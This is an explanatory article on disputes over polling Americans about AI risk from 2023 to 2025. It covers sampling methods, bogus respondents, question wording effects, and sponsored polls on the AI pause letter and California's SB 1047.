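# Disputes over how to poll the public on AI risk, 2023 to 2025

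## Who polled the public on AI risk, and how they chose whom to ask

Polls on AI risk ask samples of the public whether they fear that artificial intelligence could do great harm, including causing human extinction, and what they want governments and companies to do about it. Such polls multiplied in the United States in 2023, after two public statements by non-profits. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the largest AI systems, which more than 1,000 technology leaders signed. In May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent figures in the AI industry and AI research signed it.

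On 3 April, YouGov (2023), a commercial firm that surveys people online, ran its own poll about the pause. It ran a second poll with altered questions a few days later. The firm also runs surveys for clients, who decide whether and how to publish the results, according to YouGov's *Methodology*. One client was the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a pro-caution advocacy organisation according to AI Impacts, a research group that collects polls on AI. A headline about "a YouGov poll" may therefore refer to YouGov's own survey or a client's.

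Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in the effective altruism movement, designed its April 2023 poll to replicate and extend YouGov's, and in June it asked about the CAIS statement. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research body, asked about AI more broadly, for example in *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*. Universities and news organisations polled too. In January, before either statement, Monmouth University (2023) had asked about AI as a threat to human existence. Reuters commissioned Ipsos, and Axios worked with Morning Consult, which describes its online method in *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023).

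| Pollster | Dates in 2023 | Adults | Source of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University | 26–30 January | 805 | Random sample |
| YouGov | 3 April | 20,810 | Opt-in panel |
| Morning Consult | 3–6 April | 2,203 | Online sample |
| YouGov | 7–11 April | 1,000 | Opt-in panel |
| Rethink Priorities | 14 April | 2,444 | Online sample |
| Rethink Priorities | 2–3 June | 2,407 | Prolific, an online pool |
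| Pew Research Center | 31 July–6 August | 11,201 | Probability panel |

No organisation ran a comprehensive, long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI, as Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*. Readers had to compare single polls that used different methods. They disagreed about whether the samples resembled the public, whether the questions were fair, and whether respondents gave real opinions or made up answers on the spot. The complaint about samples is fairly weak, except when applied to the results for people under 30.

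### From a sample to a national figure

YouGov uses an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys. Any adult living in the United States can join, usually after seeing an advertisement or a link on a partner website, and members earn points they can exchange for small amounts of money. Because members of such a panel are not randomly selected, a pollster does not know anyone's probability of being in it, as Gallup notes.

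The firm's answer is sample matching, which YouGov (2026) describes step by step. It starts from the American Community Survey, a large government survey that stands in for the whole adult population, and draws a random "target sample" from it. The people in the target sample never answer the poll. For each of them, YouGov looks for the most similar available respondent from its own panel, using a distance of this form:

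D(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ · dₖ(xᵢₖ, xⱼₖ)

Here i is a person in the target sample, j is a panel member, dₖ is the gap between them on trait k (such as age or education), and wₖ is the importance the analyst gives that trait. The closest matches form the sample. YouGov then weights the sample, counting some respondents more than others until it matches the population on traits such as age, race, education and past vote.

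Matching yields a correct figure only if three conditions hold. Panel members and non-members who share all the matching traits must, on average, give the same answers. Answers must change gradually from one trait value to the next, so that a near match is good enough. And the panel must include people across the full range of every trait that matters. YouGov says it cannot meet the last condition for computer usage, because no panellist lacks experience with computers. This is a drawback in a poll about AI, where that experience may affect people's answers.

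Rethink Priorities took a different route in June 2023. It sampled 2,503 people from Prolific and kept the 2,407 who consented, answered the questions and passed attention checks. It then used multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). The regression estimates how answers vary with age, sex, race, household income, education, party and place of residence. From this the analysts predict an answer for every combination of traits, for instance a middle-aged Republican woman with a degree in Ohio, even if few such people took part. Poststratification adds the predictions up in proportion to the real population:

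national estimate = Σ (N_c × p_c) / Σ N_c

where N_c is the number of adults with combination c and p_c is the predicted share of them who give the answer. The method can repair a sample with too many graduates. Like matching, it relies on the Prolific users within each combination thinking like everyone else within it.

A probability panel recruits its members by random selection. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2023), the centre draws a random sample of households from the Postal Service's address file, writes to them enclosing a small payment, and asks the adult with the next birthday to join. It gives a tablet and an internet connection to panellists who have none at home. Each person's starting weight reflects their chance of being selected, and later adjustments align the panel with the population on many traits, including how often people use the internet.

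The panel still loses many people to refusal and dropout. In Pew Research Center's July 2023 wave, 86% of the panelists sampled responded. But only 11% of the people contacted for the original recruitment surveys had answered them, 71% of those invited to the panel had then joined, and 49% of those who joined were still active. Multiplying these rates gives a cumulative response rate of about 3%. A probability panel therefore also depends on weighting, though it starts from a list that covers nearly everyone.

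Most pollsters publish a margin of error. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. With 1,000 respondents and p at one half, the margin is 3.1 points, close to the 3 points YouGov reported for its second April poll. Weighting widens the margin. The formula gives 3.5 points for Monmouth's 805 respondents, but the published figure was 5.7, according to The Hill's *78 percent say AI-written news articles would be a bad thing* (2023).

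The margin of error covers only random sampling error. It does not account for question wording, respondents trying to look good, or some groups being more willing than others to take surveys. YouGov adds that weighting cannot correct for characteristics it does not include. The formula gives a margin of 0.7 points for the 20,810 answers of 3 April, but if the panel had too many worried people, the sample would too, despite its size.

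Pew Research Center tried to measure the errors that the margin of error leaves out. Its *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three opt-in samples and three probability-based panels, all surveyed in 2021, with 28 facts known from government sources, on topics such as smoking and voting. The opt-in samples were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points and the probability panels by 2.6. But the probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points. Pew did not name the vendors and applied its own weighting to every sample, so the 5.8-point figure does not measure the accuracy of YouGov's matching.

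Research on public opinion about AI relies heavily on non-probability samples, which are less accurate than probability samples. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) found that 43% of 112 studies used online samples with no quotas or adjustments, 39% used online samples with quotas or adjustments, and 18% used probability samples. The YouGov and Rethink Priorities polls are in the second group.

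### The objection about internet-savvy respondents

In April 2023 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where AI risk is often discussed, argued that YouGov's figures on extinction might be too high. People without internet access cannot join the panel, and people who are less comfortable online are less likely to. If internet-savvy people worry more about AI, perhaps because they understand the issue better, the panel will be more worried than the public. The commenter acknowledged that the figures could instead be too low, since people who fear computers may avoid them.

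The commenter's example was gambling in Britain. Sturgis and Kuha (2022), in *How survey mode affects estimates of the prevalence of gambling harm*, noted that a 2019 YouGov survey had classed 2.7% of British adults as problem gamblers, while the Health Survey for England, which sends interviewers to randomly selected homes, had found 0.4% a year earlier. They compared eight surveys on a broader measure, the share of adults with any sign of gambling harm. That share was about 4% in the health surveys and between 7.4% and 16% in the online surveys.

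Opt-in recruitment cannot be the only cause of the gap, because three of the high online figures came from panels recruited at random from postal addresses. Sturgis and Kuha found that light internet users had dropped out of one of these panels faster than heavy users, so a randomly recruited panel can also come to over-represent heavy internet users. The online figures were not necessarily wrong, either. In *Three Experiments on the Causes of Differences in Estimates of Gambling*, Sturgis, Kuha and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned panel members to a telephone interview or an online questionnaire, and the measured rate of gambling harm was 4.4 points higher online. People seem to hide gambling problems from interviewers, so part of the original gap probably came from under-reporting in the health surveys.

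The objection depends on a link between AI use and concern about AI, and YouGov's second April poll found one. In that poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, against 37% of people who never used them. Because the gap is 26 points, a sample with 10 points too many frequent users and 10 points too few people who never use AI would overstate concern by 2.6 points. The imbalance would have to reach about 23 points to turn a true 40% into the 46% that YouGov reported. Weighting by age and education has probably removed some of the imbalance, because those traits are correlated with the use of new technology.

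Rethink Priorities tested the objection more directly on its June 2023 sample. It asked people how often they used the internet, reweighted the answers accordingly, and found little if any difference from its main estimates. This does not fully answer the commenter, because even infrequent internet users on Prolific have signed up for online studies, and no online poll reaches people who are entirely offline. In 2021, about 7% of American adults said they never used the internet. Even if none of them feared extinction by AI, including them would lower YouGov's 46% only to about 43%.

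A German comparison suggests that the way respondents are recruited distorts figures on AI use more than figures on attitudes to AI. GESIS's *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025) compared 2023 answers from people who had joined a panel through Facebook and Instagram advertisements with answers from a random sample. The two groups' percentages for ChatGPT use differed by 37% in relative terms, and the advertisement group had twice the share of regular users. The average difference was 15% on four statements about AI, such as whether it helps with work, none of which concerned extinction.

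Monmouth's poll is some evidence against a large upward bias. In its random sample, interviewed before the open letters, 55% were worried about a threat to human existence, compared with 46% in YouGov's panel, though the two questions differed.

### Bogus answers and the under-30s

Some people in opt-in panels click through for the reward instead of answering sincerely, and they tend to choose positive answers. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes a 2022 test in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, when the true share rounds to zero. Many of these respondents may not be young, since people who answer falsely may also give a false age to get past screening questions.

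The problem became widely known through a poll that YouGov ran for *The Economist* in December 2023, in which 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center asked its probability panel the same question, 3% agreed. Sides (2024), a political scientist who uses YouGov's data, replied in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* that opt-in polls had done better than probability polls in the 2020 election and that YouGov was among the better opt-in firms. He advised more caution about findings on small subgroups and controversial subjects. Pew takes a similar position in *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, accepting that the two kinds of poll may agree on the opinion of all adults and placing the errors in estimates of rare behaviours and in results for young adults.

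Concern about AI is not rare, so false yes answers would distort the national figure less than they would distort an estimate of a rare opinion. Pew's benchmarking study found that 8% of adults in opt-in samples said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions. If 8% of YouGov's respondents had answered that way, and all of them had said they were concerned about extinction, removing them would lower YouGov's figure from 46% to about 41%.

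The figure for young adults is much less reliable. YouGov reported concern among 60% of adults under 30 and 30% of those aged 65 and over. The Holocaust result would arise if about 17.5% of the supposed under-30s had agreed insincerely. The same share of false answers about AI would put real concern in that group near 51%. In the December poll, 48% of under-30s also opposed legal abortion in all or most circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's polling. If insincere answers explain that whole difference, real concern about AI falls to about 41%. These rough calculations assume that insincere answers were as common in the April poll as in the December one.

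The pattern of age gaps in YouGov's results fits this suspicion. The gap was about as wide for alien invasion and asteroid impact as for AI, but it disappeared for nuclear weapons and world war. Insincere "concerned" answers inflate the share of concerned people most when few are truly concerned, and hardly at all when most already are. But a real difference in outlook between generations could produce the same pattern.

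Screening helps only partly. YouGov removes respondents who answer too fast or keep repeating the same choice, but Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, published in August 2026, reports that such checks miss most bogus respondents. Screening with questions to which almost no one could truthfully answer yes, such as whether they have visited the International Space Station, worked better. It cut the share of people who said yes to nearly everything from 7% to 1%, though other signs of careless answering remained.

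Other pollsters did not find that young people were the most worried. NJB Magazine reported that in Monmouth's random sample, 61% of people aged 55 and over were worried about AI as a threat to human existence, compared with 55% overall. When Rethink Priorities asked about the CAIS statement, people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with it, although most of them still supported it.

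## How question wording changed the answers

Even a sample that mirrors the public can give a misleading figure if the question favours one answer. A wording effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is phrased. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a January 2003 survey in which 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. An order effect is a change caused by earlier questions in the same survey. In December 2008, 88% of people were dissatisfied with the state of the country if they had just given their opinion of President George W. Bush, compared with 78% if they had not.

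To detect these effects, pollsters run a split-sample test, in which they randomly give respondents different versions of a question. If the groups' answers differ by more than sampling error, the likely cause is the version they saw. Comparing two separate polls gives weaker evidence, because the polls usually differ in sample, date and answer options as well as wording. Most disputes over AI polls rest on such comparisons.

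### The question about a pause

In YouGov's poll of 3 April 2023, 69% of 20,810 adults supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, including 41% who supported it strongly, and 13% opposed it. YouGov first told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter, and quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity".

Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of Rethink Priorities, thought highly of the poll but objected that its question mentioned supporters of the pause but not opponents. He expected this to push people towards support and said an ideal question would present both sides.

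YouGov tested the objection within days, in a poll of 7–11 April that randomly gave each of 1,000 adult citizens one of three versions of the question. The first asked only whether they would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". The second repeated the original text. The third added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that could bring "enormous social and economic benefits". Rethink Priorities asked its own version on 14 April.

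| Poll | What people read first | Support | Oppose | Took no side | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | The letter | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Nothing | 57% | 22% | 21% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter | 61% | 19% | 20% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter and its critics | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities, 14 April | The letter and leaders who disagreed | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |

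YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, at least for the versions it tested. The sample was too small to support much more than that. The 95% margin for the gap between two groups is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who support the pause and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. With about 333 people per version, the margin is roughly 7.5 points. The original text got 4 points more support than the plain question, so its true effect could lie anywhere between a drop of 3.5 points and a rise of 11.5. The test could therefore rule out only large effects. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true effect of 4 points, YouGov would have needed about 2,350 people per version. Its first poll was easily big enough. If YouGov had split those 20,810 people into three groups, the margin would have been 1.6 points.

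The critics' argument was also mild, because it mentioned no specific harm from a pause, such as a delay to new medicines. When Pew's Iraq question mentioned a specific harm, support fell by 25 points. Stronger arguments might change opinion on AI more, as rival polls on a California AI bill suggested in 2024.

A bigger change came from something other than the text. The original wording got 69% on 3 April and 61% about a week later, a drop of 8 points, when sampling error would explain only about 5. Three other things had changed:

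- **Question order.** In the first poll, people had just answered a question about AI overtaking human intelligence. In the second, they had already considered nine ways humanity might end, which could have made a pause seem more urgent or made AI seem minor next to nuclear war.
- **Population.** The second poll left out non-citizens. They make up less than a tenth of American adults, so even unanimous support among them would have added no more than 4 points to the first figure.
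- **Date.** The first poll took place sooner after the letter came out, as YouGov pointed out.

If the figures are taken at face value, the text accounts for 4 points of the 12-point difference between 69% and 57%, and these other changes account for the remaining 8.

Elsey and Moss (2023) reported the Rethink Priorities result in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*. Their question mentioned "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000, and added the view of other technology leaders who disagreed. They suggested that this more neutral framing might explain the lower support. (The copy that Rethink Priorities (2023) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum also gives 21 April as the survey date, but the full report's disclosures give 14 April.)

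Balance alone probably does not explain Rethink Priorities' lower support, because YouGov's version with critics got 60%, 9 points more. Respondents may have given more weight to dissenting technology leaders than to unnamed critics, and the two pollsters used different samples. Rethink Priorities also let people say they were neutral, but this mattered little, since 24% took no side, compared with 18% to 21% in YouGov's polls. The poll with the lowest support had 18 points less support than the one with the highest, and 12 points more opposition.

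In June 2023, Rethink Priorities showed people the CAIS statement on extinction and asked whether they agreed with it and whether they supported it, varying which question came first. The choice of verb made almost no difference: 59% agreed and 58% supported it, while 26% disagreed and 22% opposed it. Both questions are open to a bias described by Pew Research Center, in which some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them, especially if they know little about the subject. Pew recommends offering a choice between two opposing statements instead.

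### Concern, likelihood and probability

On 3 April, YouGov (2023) also asked how concerned people were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned. This question came straight after the one about the pause, so the letter's reference to "profound risks" might have raised the figure.

In the second poll, YouGov moved the pause question to after the one about extinction. It also listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction and skipped the concern question for the 10% who thought extinction by AI was impossible. Again, 46% were concerned, which suggests that the order of questions had not inflated the first result by much. But the changes may have cancelled out, if moving the pause question lowered concern and a series of questions about the end of humanity raised it. When YouGov asked the concern question again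 in November 2023, 43% of 1,989 adults were concerned.

A stable figure can still be hard to interpret. Elsey and Moss pointed out that "concerned" could refer to how probable people think extinction is, how bad it would be, how anxious they feel about it, or some mixture of these. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million could reasonably answer "very concerned" because the outcome would be so terrible.

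In YouGov's second poll, people were not always concerned about the causes of extinction they thought likely. While 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, only 42% were concerned about it, perhaps because some believers do not see it as a bad outcome. For AI the two figures were close, at 44% for likelihood and 46% for concern.

Before naming any causes, the YouGov poll also asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were concerned. That figure should be the highest, since anyone concerned about extinction from a specific cause should also be concerned about extinction. Concern about AI was 3 points higher, which could be chance, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity. Naming a vivid cause seems to raise concern by itself. YouGov attributed the pattern to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific scenario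 more likely than the broader event that includes it.

Elsey and Moss asked about likelihood alone and set time limits. They estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. YouGov's 44% came from a question with no time limit, so respondents could have been thinking of the very distant future. The time limit may not explain the whole gap, because "moderately likely" sounds a little stronger than YouGov's "somewhat likely".

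People might also hide an unusual fear from a pollster. To check for this, Elsey and Moss asked respondents to guess how many other Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years. The median guess was 13%, a little above the 9% who said they held that view themselves. Some people may have understated their own fears, or they may have overestimated everyone else's.

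The figures are lower still when people have to choose among threats. When Elsey and Moss asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. In August 2025, YouGov let people choose up to three causes from a longer list, and 16% included robots or AI. Someone who ranks AI fourth would count as concerned in YouGov's 2023 polls but would not be counted in either of these figures.

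In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26%, the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. An estimated 13% of adults would answer exactly zero. The three figures differ because a minority gave very high numbers, which pulled up the mean. Rethink Priorities advised publishing the whole distribution for this reason.

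A journalist could therefore have written any of these headlines in mid-2023 without misreporting a number:

| Possible headline | Result behind it |
|---|---|
| Nearly half of Americans fear AI could end humanity | 46% very or somewhat concerned (YouGov) |
| One in five think AI could well wipe us out within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely (Elsey and Moss) |
| Fewer than one in ten expect AI to wipe us out within a decade | 9% at least moderately likely (Elsey and Moss) |
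| Americans see a one-in-four chance of extinction by AI | Mean of 26% by 2100 (Rethink Priorities) |
| Half of Americans put the risk at 15% or less | Median of 15% by 2100 (Rethink Priorities) |
| Most common estimate of AI extinction risk is just 1% | Most common answer by 2100 (Rethink Priorities) |

Questions about likelihood and concern still gave different figures in 2026. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology", not necessarily AI, would end the human race.

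### What people mean by "AI"

The early polls differed most on whether AI would do more good than harm. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of adults expected more good, 41% more harm and 46% equal amounts. In April, Elsey and Moss estimated that 48% expected more good, 31% more harm and 19% equal amounts.

Monmouth first told people that AI is sometimes described as "computers being able to think for themselves". It then asked what would happen if scientists "really were able to develop" such computers, which makes AI sound like a future invention instead of software people already use. Elsey and Moss suspected that the description made people imagine hostile machines.

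The few months between the polls probably do not explain the difference. Monmouth had asked the same question in 2015 and got almost the same answers, although the share of people who had heard a lot about AI developments had since risen from 12% to 35%. The answer options explain some of the difference, because Rethink Priorities offered more grades of good and harm, which let people report a slight leaning. But even if everyone who left the middle category had moved to the "good" side, the share expecting more good would have risen only from 9% to 36%.

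The two polls also differed when their wording was very similar. Both asked about a federal agency to regulate AI, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. Monmouth found 55% in favour and 41% opposed, while Elsey and Moss estimated 70% and 21%. Differences in the samples or in how people took part, by telephone or online, must account for part of that gap, and they could have affected the question about good and harm too. Monmouth's description of AI is a plausible cause of much of the disagreement, but only a split-sample test could show how much.

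Other names for the technology may also suggest different things. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) pointed out that researchers have used words such as "algorithm", "robot" and "artificial intelligence" for the same kinds of decision-making systems, and that "automated system" may sound less advanced than "artificial intelligence".

Pew Research Center's regular question asks, without describing AI, whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In August 2023, 52% said they were more concerned, 10% more excited and 36% equally both. In June 2025 the figures were 50%, 10% and 38% (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*).

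Kennedy and colleagues compared the 50% with 37% in 2021, but the 2021 question described AI differently, as computer programs that learn human tasks such as recognising speech (Pew Research Center, 2026). Concern still rose when the wording stayed the same, with the share who were more concerned than excited going from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following August.

In 2025, Kennedy and colleagues asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why, and the most common worry was that AI would weaken human skills and connections. Pew's figure therefore does not measure fear of extinction. The public can also be more concerned than excited about AI overall and still see some uses as helpful. In 2023, 49% told Pew Research Center that AI did more to help than hurt people looking for products online, while 53% said it did more to hurt than help privacy. Quinnipiac University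 (2026) similarly found that 64% expected more harm than good from AI in education, compared with 45% in health care.

For *What Do People Really Think About AI?* (2026), the firm Second Raven asked 500 American adults in October 2025 whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking of when they answered. Most were thinking of tools such as ChatGPT, while others had in mind search algorithms, fitness trackers or something futuristic.

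Respondents' answers varied with whose interests they had considered. Among people who had thought only about effects on individuals, 62% said the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had also considered effects on society, such as job losses, 31% said the benefits were greater and 39% disagreed.

Second Raven concluded that people's answers depended entirely on what they were thinking about. The study cannot show that, because it did not randomly assign people to think about themselves or about society. People who already disliked AI may have been more likely to bring up its social effects, and the interviewer asked for their reasons only after they had answered. But the gap is far too large to be sampling error, and it suggests one reason why Pew's question and questions about useful products get such different results.

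In April 2023, more Americans supported a pause than opposed one under all four wordings of the question. Support ranged from 51% to 69%, so whether a clear majority wanted a pause depends on the wording. Pew has found more people concerned than excited about AI every time it has asked since 2021. Polls differed on whether more people expected AI to do more good than harm or more harm than good.

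## Who paid for the polls and who wrote the questions

Groups that campaign for or against AI regulation paid for many of the polls and usually wrote the questions as well. Critics often treat three complaints about such polls as one: that the sponsor has a stake in the result, that the question is leading, and that the sponsor released only the results it liked. But a poll can have one of these faults without the others. In April 2023, for example, YouGov was not campaigning on the issue, yet its first question about a pause quoted only the pause's supporters. A sponsor's stake is a good reason to read the question closely, but it does not make the answers wrong. Readers can spot a leading question if they have the full questionnaire, which is why late or partial release matters.

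Strictly speaking, a push poll is persuasion disguised as a survey. A campaign contacts large numbers of voters to spread a claim while pretending to ask their opinion, and has little use for the answers. In disputes over AI, critics nearly always use the term for a real survey with a leading question. Message testing is also real research, but its purpose is to find the arguments that move opinion. Its results show how people respond to an argument, so it is misleading for a sponsor to present them as what the public already thinks.

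### An advocacy group with its own polls

Daniel Colson founded the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) in 2023. AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* announced the organisation and its first poll. In it, AIPI said its core mission was to "demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns about the future of AI". It planned to "gauge and shape public opinion" and to press lawmakers to act. Its current website describes it in milder terms, as an independent research organisation. Colson also runs a separate lobbying non-profit, the AI Policy Network.

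YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the first poll on 18–21 July 2023. AIPI reported that 72% preferred slowing down AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up. It also reported that 76% believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. That 76% could include people who thought the danger was remote, because the question was only about whether it was possible.

AIPI's figure of 72% for slowing down AI development depends partly on the choices people had. In a survey by the research firm Public First, listed by AI Impacts, 39% chose to continue at around the same pace, 33% wanted to slow down and 11% wanted to accelerate. AIPI's release gives no figure for keeping the current pace. The forum post *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine and 2.5% thought it was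 too slow. In all three surveys, more people wanted slower development than faster, but only AIPI found a large majority for slowing down.

In a 2026 appeal for donations, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) reported receiving about $2.3 million over 12 months. It named the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, as its main donor, with two grants worth $1.635 million in total. These figures cover a later period than the polls of 2023 and 2024, so they do not identify who paid for those polls. The appeal lists AIPI's head of policy as Peter Wildeford, who had criticised YouGov's pause question for leaving out opponents.

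### Rival descriptions of a California bill

The sharpest dispute over sponsored polls concerned California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training an AI model to write safety plans for preventing mass casualties or damage. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue a developer whose model caused or imminently threatened harm, if the developer had ignored its plan or fallen short of industry best practice.

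Both sides commissioned polls. The lobbying arm of CAIS, one of the bill's co-sponsors, found 77% support in May, according to The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) ran several polls. It had already worked with Encode Justice, a youth group that also co-sponsored the bill, on the survey reported in *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*. On the other side, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll by the firm Bold Decision. Rosenblatt (2024) described that poll for "interested parties" in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*.

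The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) then wrote another poll jointly with Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who opposed SB 1047. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* explains that the two sides worked together after criticism of earlier polls. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, called the poll an "adversarial collaboration", meaning research that opponents design together so that neither can dismiss the result.

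| | AIPI, 9 July | Chamber of Commerce, 9–12 August | AIPI and Ball, 13–14 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill would do | Make companies "conduct safety tests" and create liability for catastrophic harm | Make small startups "pay tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats" | Require safety protocols and audits, create a state board and allow civil lawsuits |
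| Case for it | AI could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | AI could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Case against it | Red tape and lost innovation; supporters are "fear mongering" | Investment and jobs would leave California | Power would become concentrated; open-source AI would suffer |
| Respondents | 1,000 | 1,005 | 1,018 |
| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |
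| Support among those who took a side | 75% | 38% | 71% |

The AI Policy Institute's *Poll* reports that in another poll, on 4–5 August, 65% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. The Chamber's fieldwork began four days later. Support was 34 points lower in the Chamber's poll than in the joint poll, and sampling error would explain only about 5 points of that gap. These were separate polls, not a split-sample test, so other differences may have contributed. For example, the Chamber offered a "neutral" answer, which 26% chose, but this cannot explain why opponents outnumbered supporters only in its poll.

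The Chamber's description was wrong about whom the bill covered. According to The American Prospect, the $100 million threshold was higher than the estimated training cost of any known model, so the law would not have applied to a small startup. The question also did not mention safety, the bill's purpose. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (Brookings, 2024) lists which developers the bill covered among several provisions that opponents had misrepresented.

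Replying for the Chamber, Denise Davis told the magazine that the question came directly from the bill's language, and highlighted the passages on financial penalties. Her reply justifies mentioning fines, but not the claim that small companies would pay them. The Chamber's question also mentioned a "new California state regulatory agency", which had a basis in the bill. The AI Policy Institute's opening question in July left the agency out. The full results, in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), show that the agency was the least popular part of the bill, with 53% in favour compared with 74% for requiring safety measures.

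An earlier question may also have influenced the Chamber's result. Just before asking about the bill, Bold Decision told people that experts thought AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, and asked how important it was for the state to lead the AI industry. They then read that the bill might drive jobs away.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called this a "push poll question", but it was one only in the loose sense. A strict push poll aims to reach as many voters as possible, whereas Bold Decision interviewed about a thousand people and reported their answers.

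AIPI's wording had faults too. Its July question had supporters cite two concrete dangers but had opponents accuse them of "fear mongering", which may have made the opponents sound dismissive. The joint question dropped that phrase and gave opponents a safety argument, that open-source AI helps research into making AI safe. Support hardly changed, which is the best evidence that AIPI's stake had not produced its earlier majorities, though it is not conclusive. The joint question also left out the warning about companies leaving California and put the supporters' case last, where people were most likely to remember it. Having AIPI and Ball write the question together also did not make the online sample more representative.

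Ball did not treat public unease about AI as something pollsters had invented. After the governor vetoed the bill on 29 September, he warned its supporters against joining a broader anti-technology alliance. Astral Codex Ten quotes him conceding that "public sentiment about AI" might make such an alliance the easiest path.

### Three results from the joint poll

The joint poll also found lower figures for the bill's side. When people read fuller arguments, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. When they read lists of prominent people and organisations on each side, 48% sided with supporters, 33% with opponents and 19% were unsure. The declining figures of 62%, 54% and 48% do not necessarily show that people's support fell as they learned more.

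However, the three questions measured different things. The first asked whether people supported the bill, after a short argument from each side. The second asked whose arguments they agreed with more, and someone can find the opponents' case stronger in places yet still want the bill. The third named supporters, including Elon Musk, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a large trade union, and critics, including Nancy Pelosi and London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco. A Democrat who liked the bill might not want to side with Musk against Pelosi.

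AIPI's early August poll is another reason to doubt that the arguments reduced support for the bill. In that poll, 70% agreed more with supporters' arguments, 5 points more than the share who supported the bill. In July the two figures were almost equal, at 57% and 59%. To measure a decline, AIPI and Ball would have had to repeat the original question after the arguments, or show the arguments to only a random half of respondents.

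### What the sponsors released

The Chamber's result appeared in Politico's California newsletter shortly before the state Assembly voted. According to The American Prospect, the Chamber did not publish the full results until later that day, so readers at first saw the 46% opposition without the question behind it. Rosenblatt also wrote that voters "express great concern" that the bill would hamper innovation and hurt jobs, but none of the five questions in the memo measured that concern. The question on the bill had mentioned job losses as a possibility, which the summary presented as something voters believed.

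The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) published its questions, but its summaries were also selective. Its *New Poll* described support in July as "even higher" among Democrats, at 71%, and independents, at 51%, although 51% is lower than the overall figure of 59%. It left out Republicans' views of the bill as a whole, which were 44% in favour and 33% against. It reported that 52% wanted the governor to sign the bill, but not that only 47% wanted their legislators to vote for it, with 38% unsure. Anyone could find the omitted figures in the full results, which the Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) also linked to.

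### State laws in 2025

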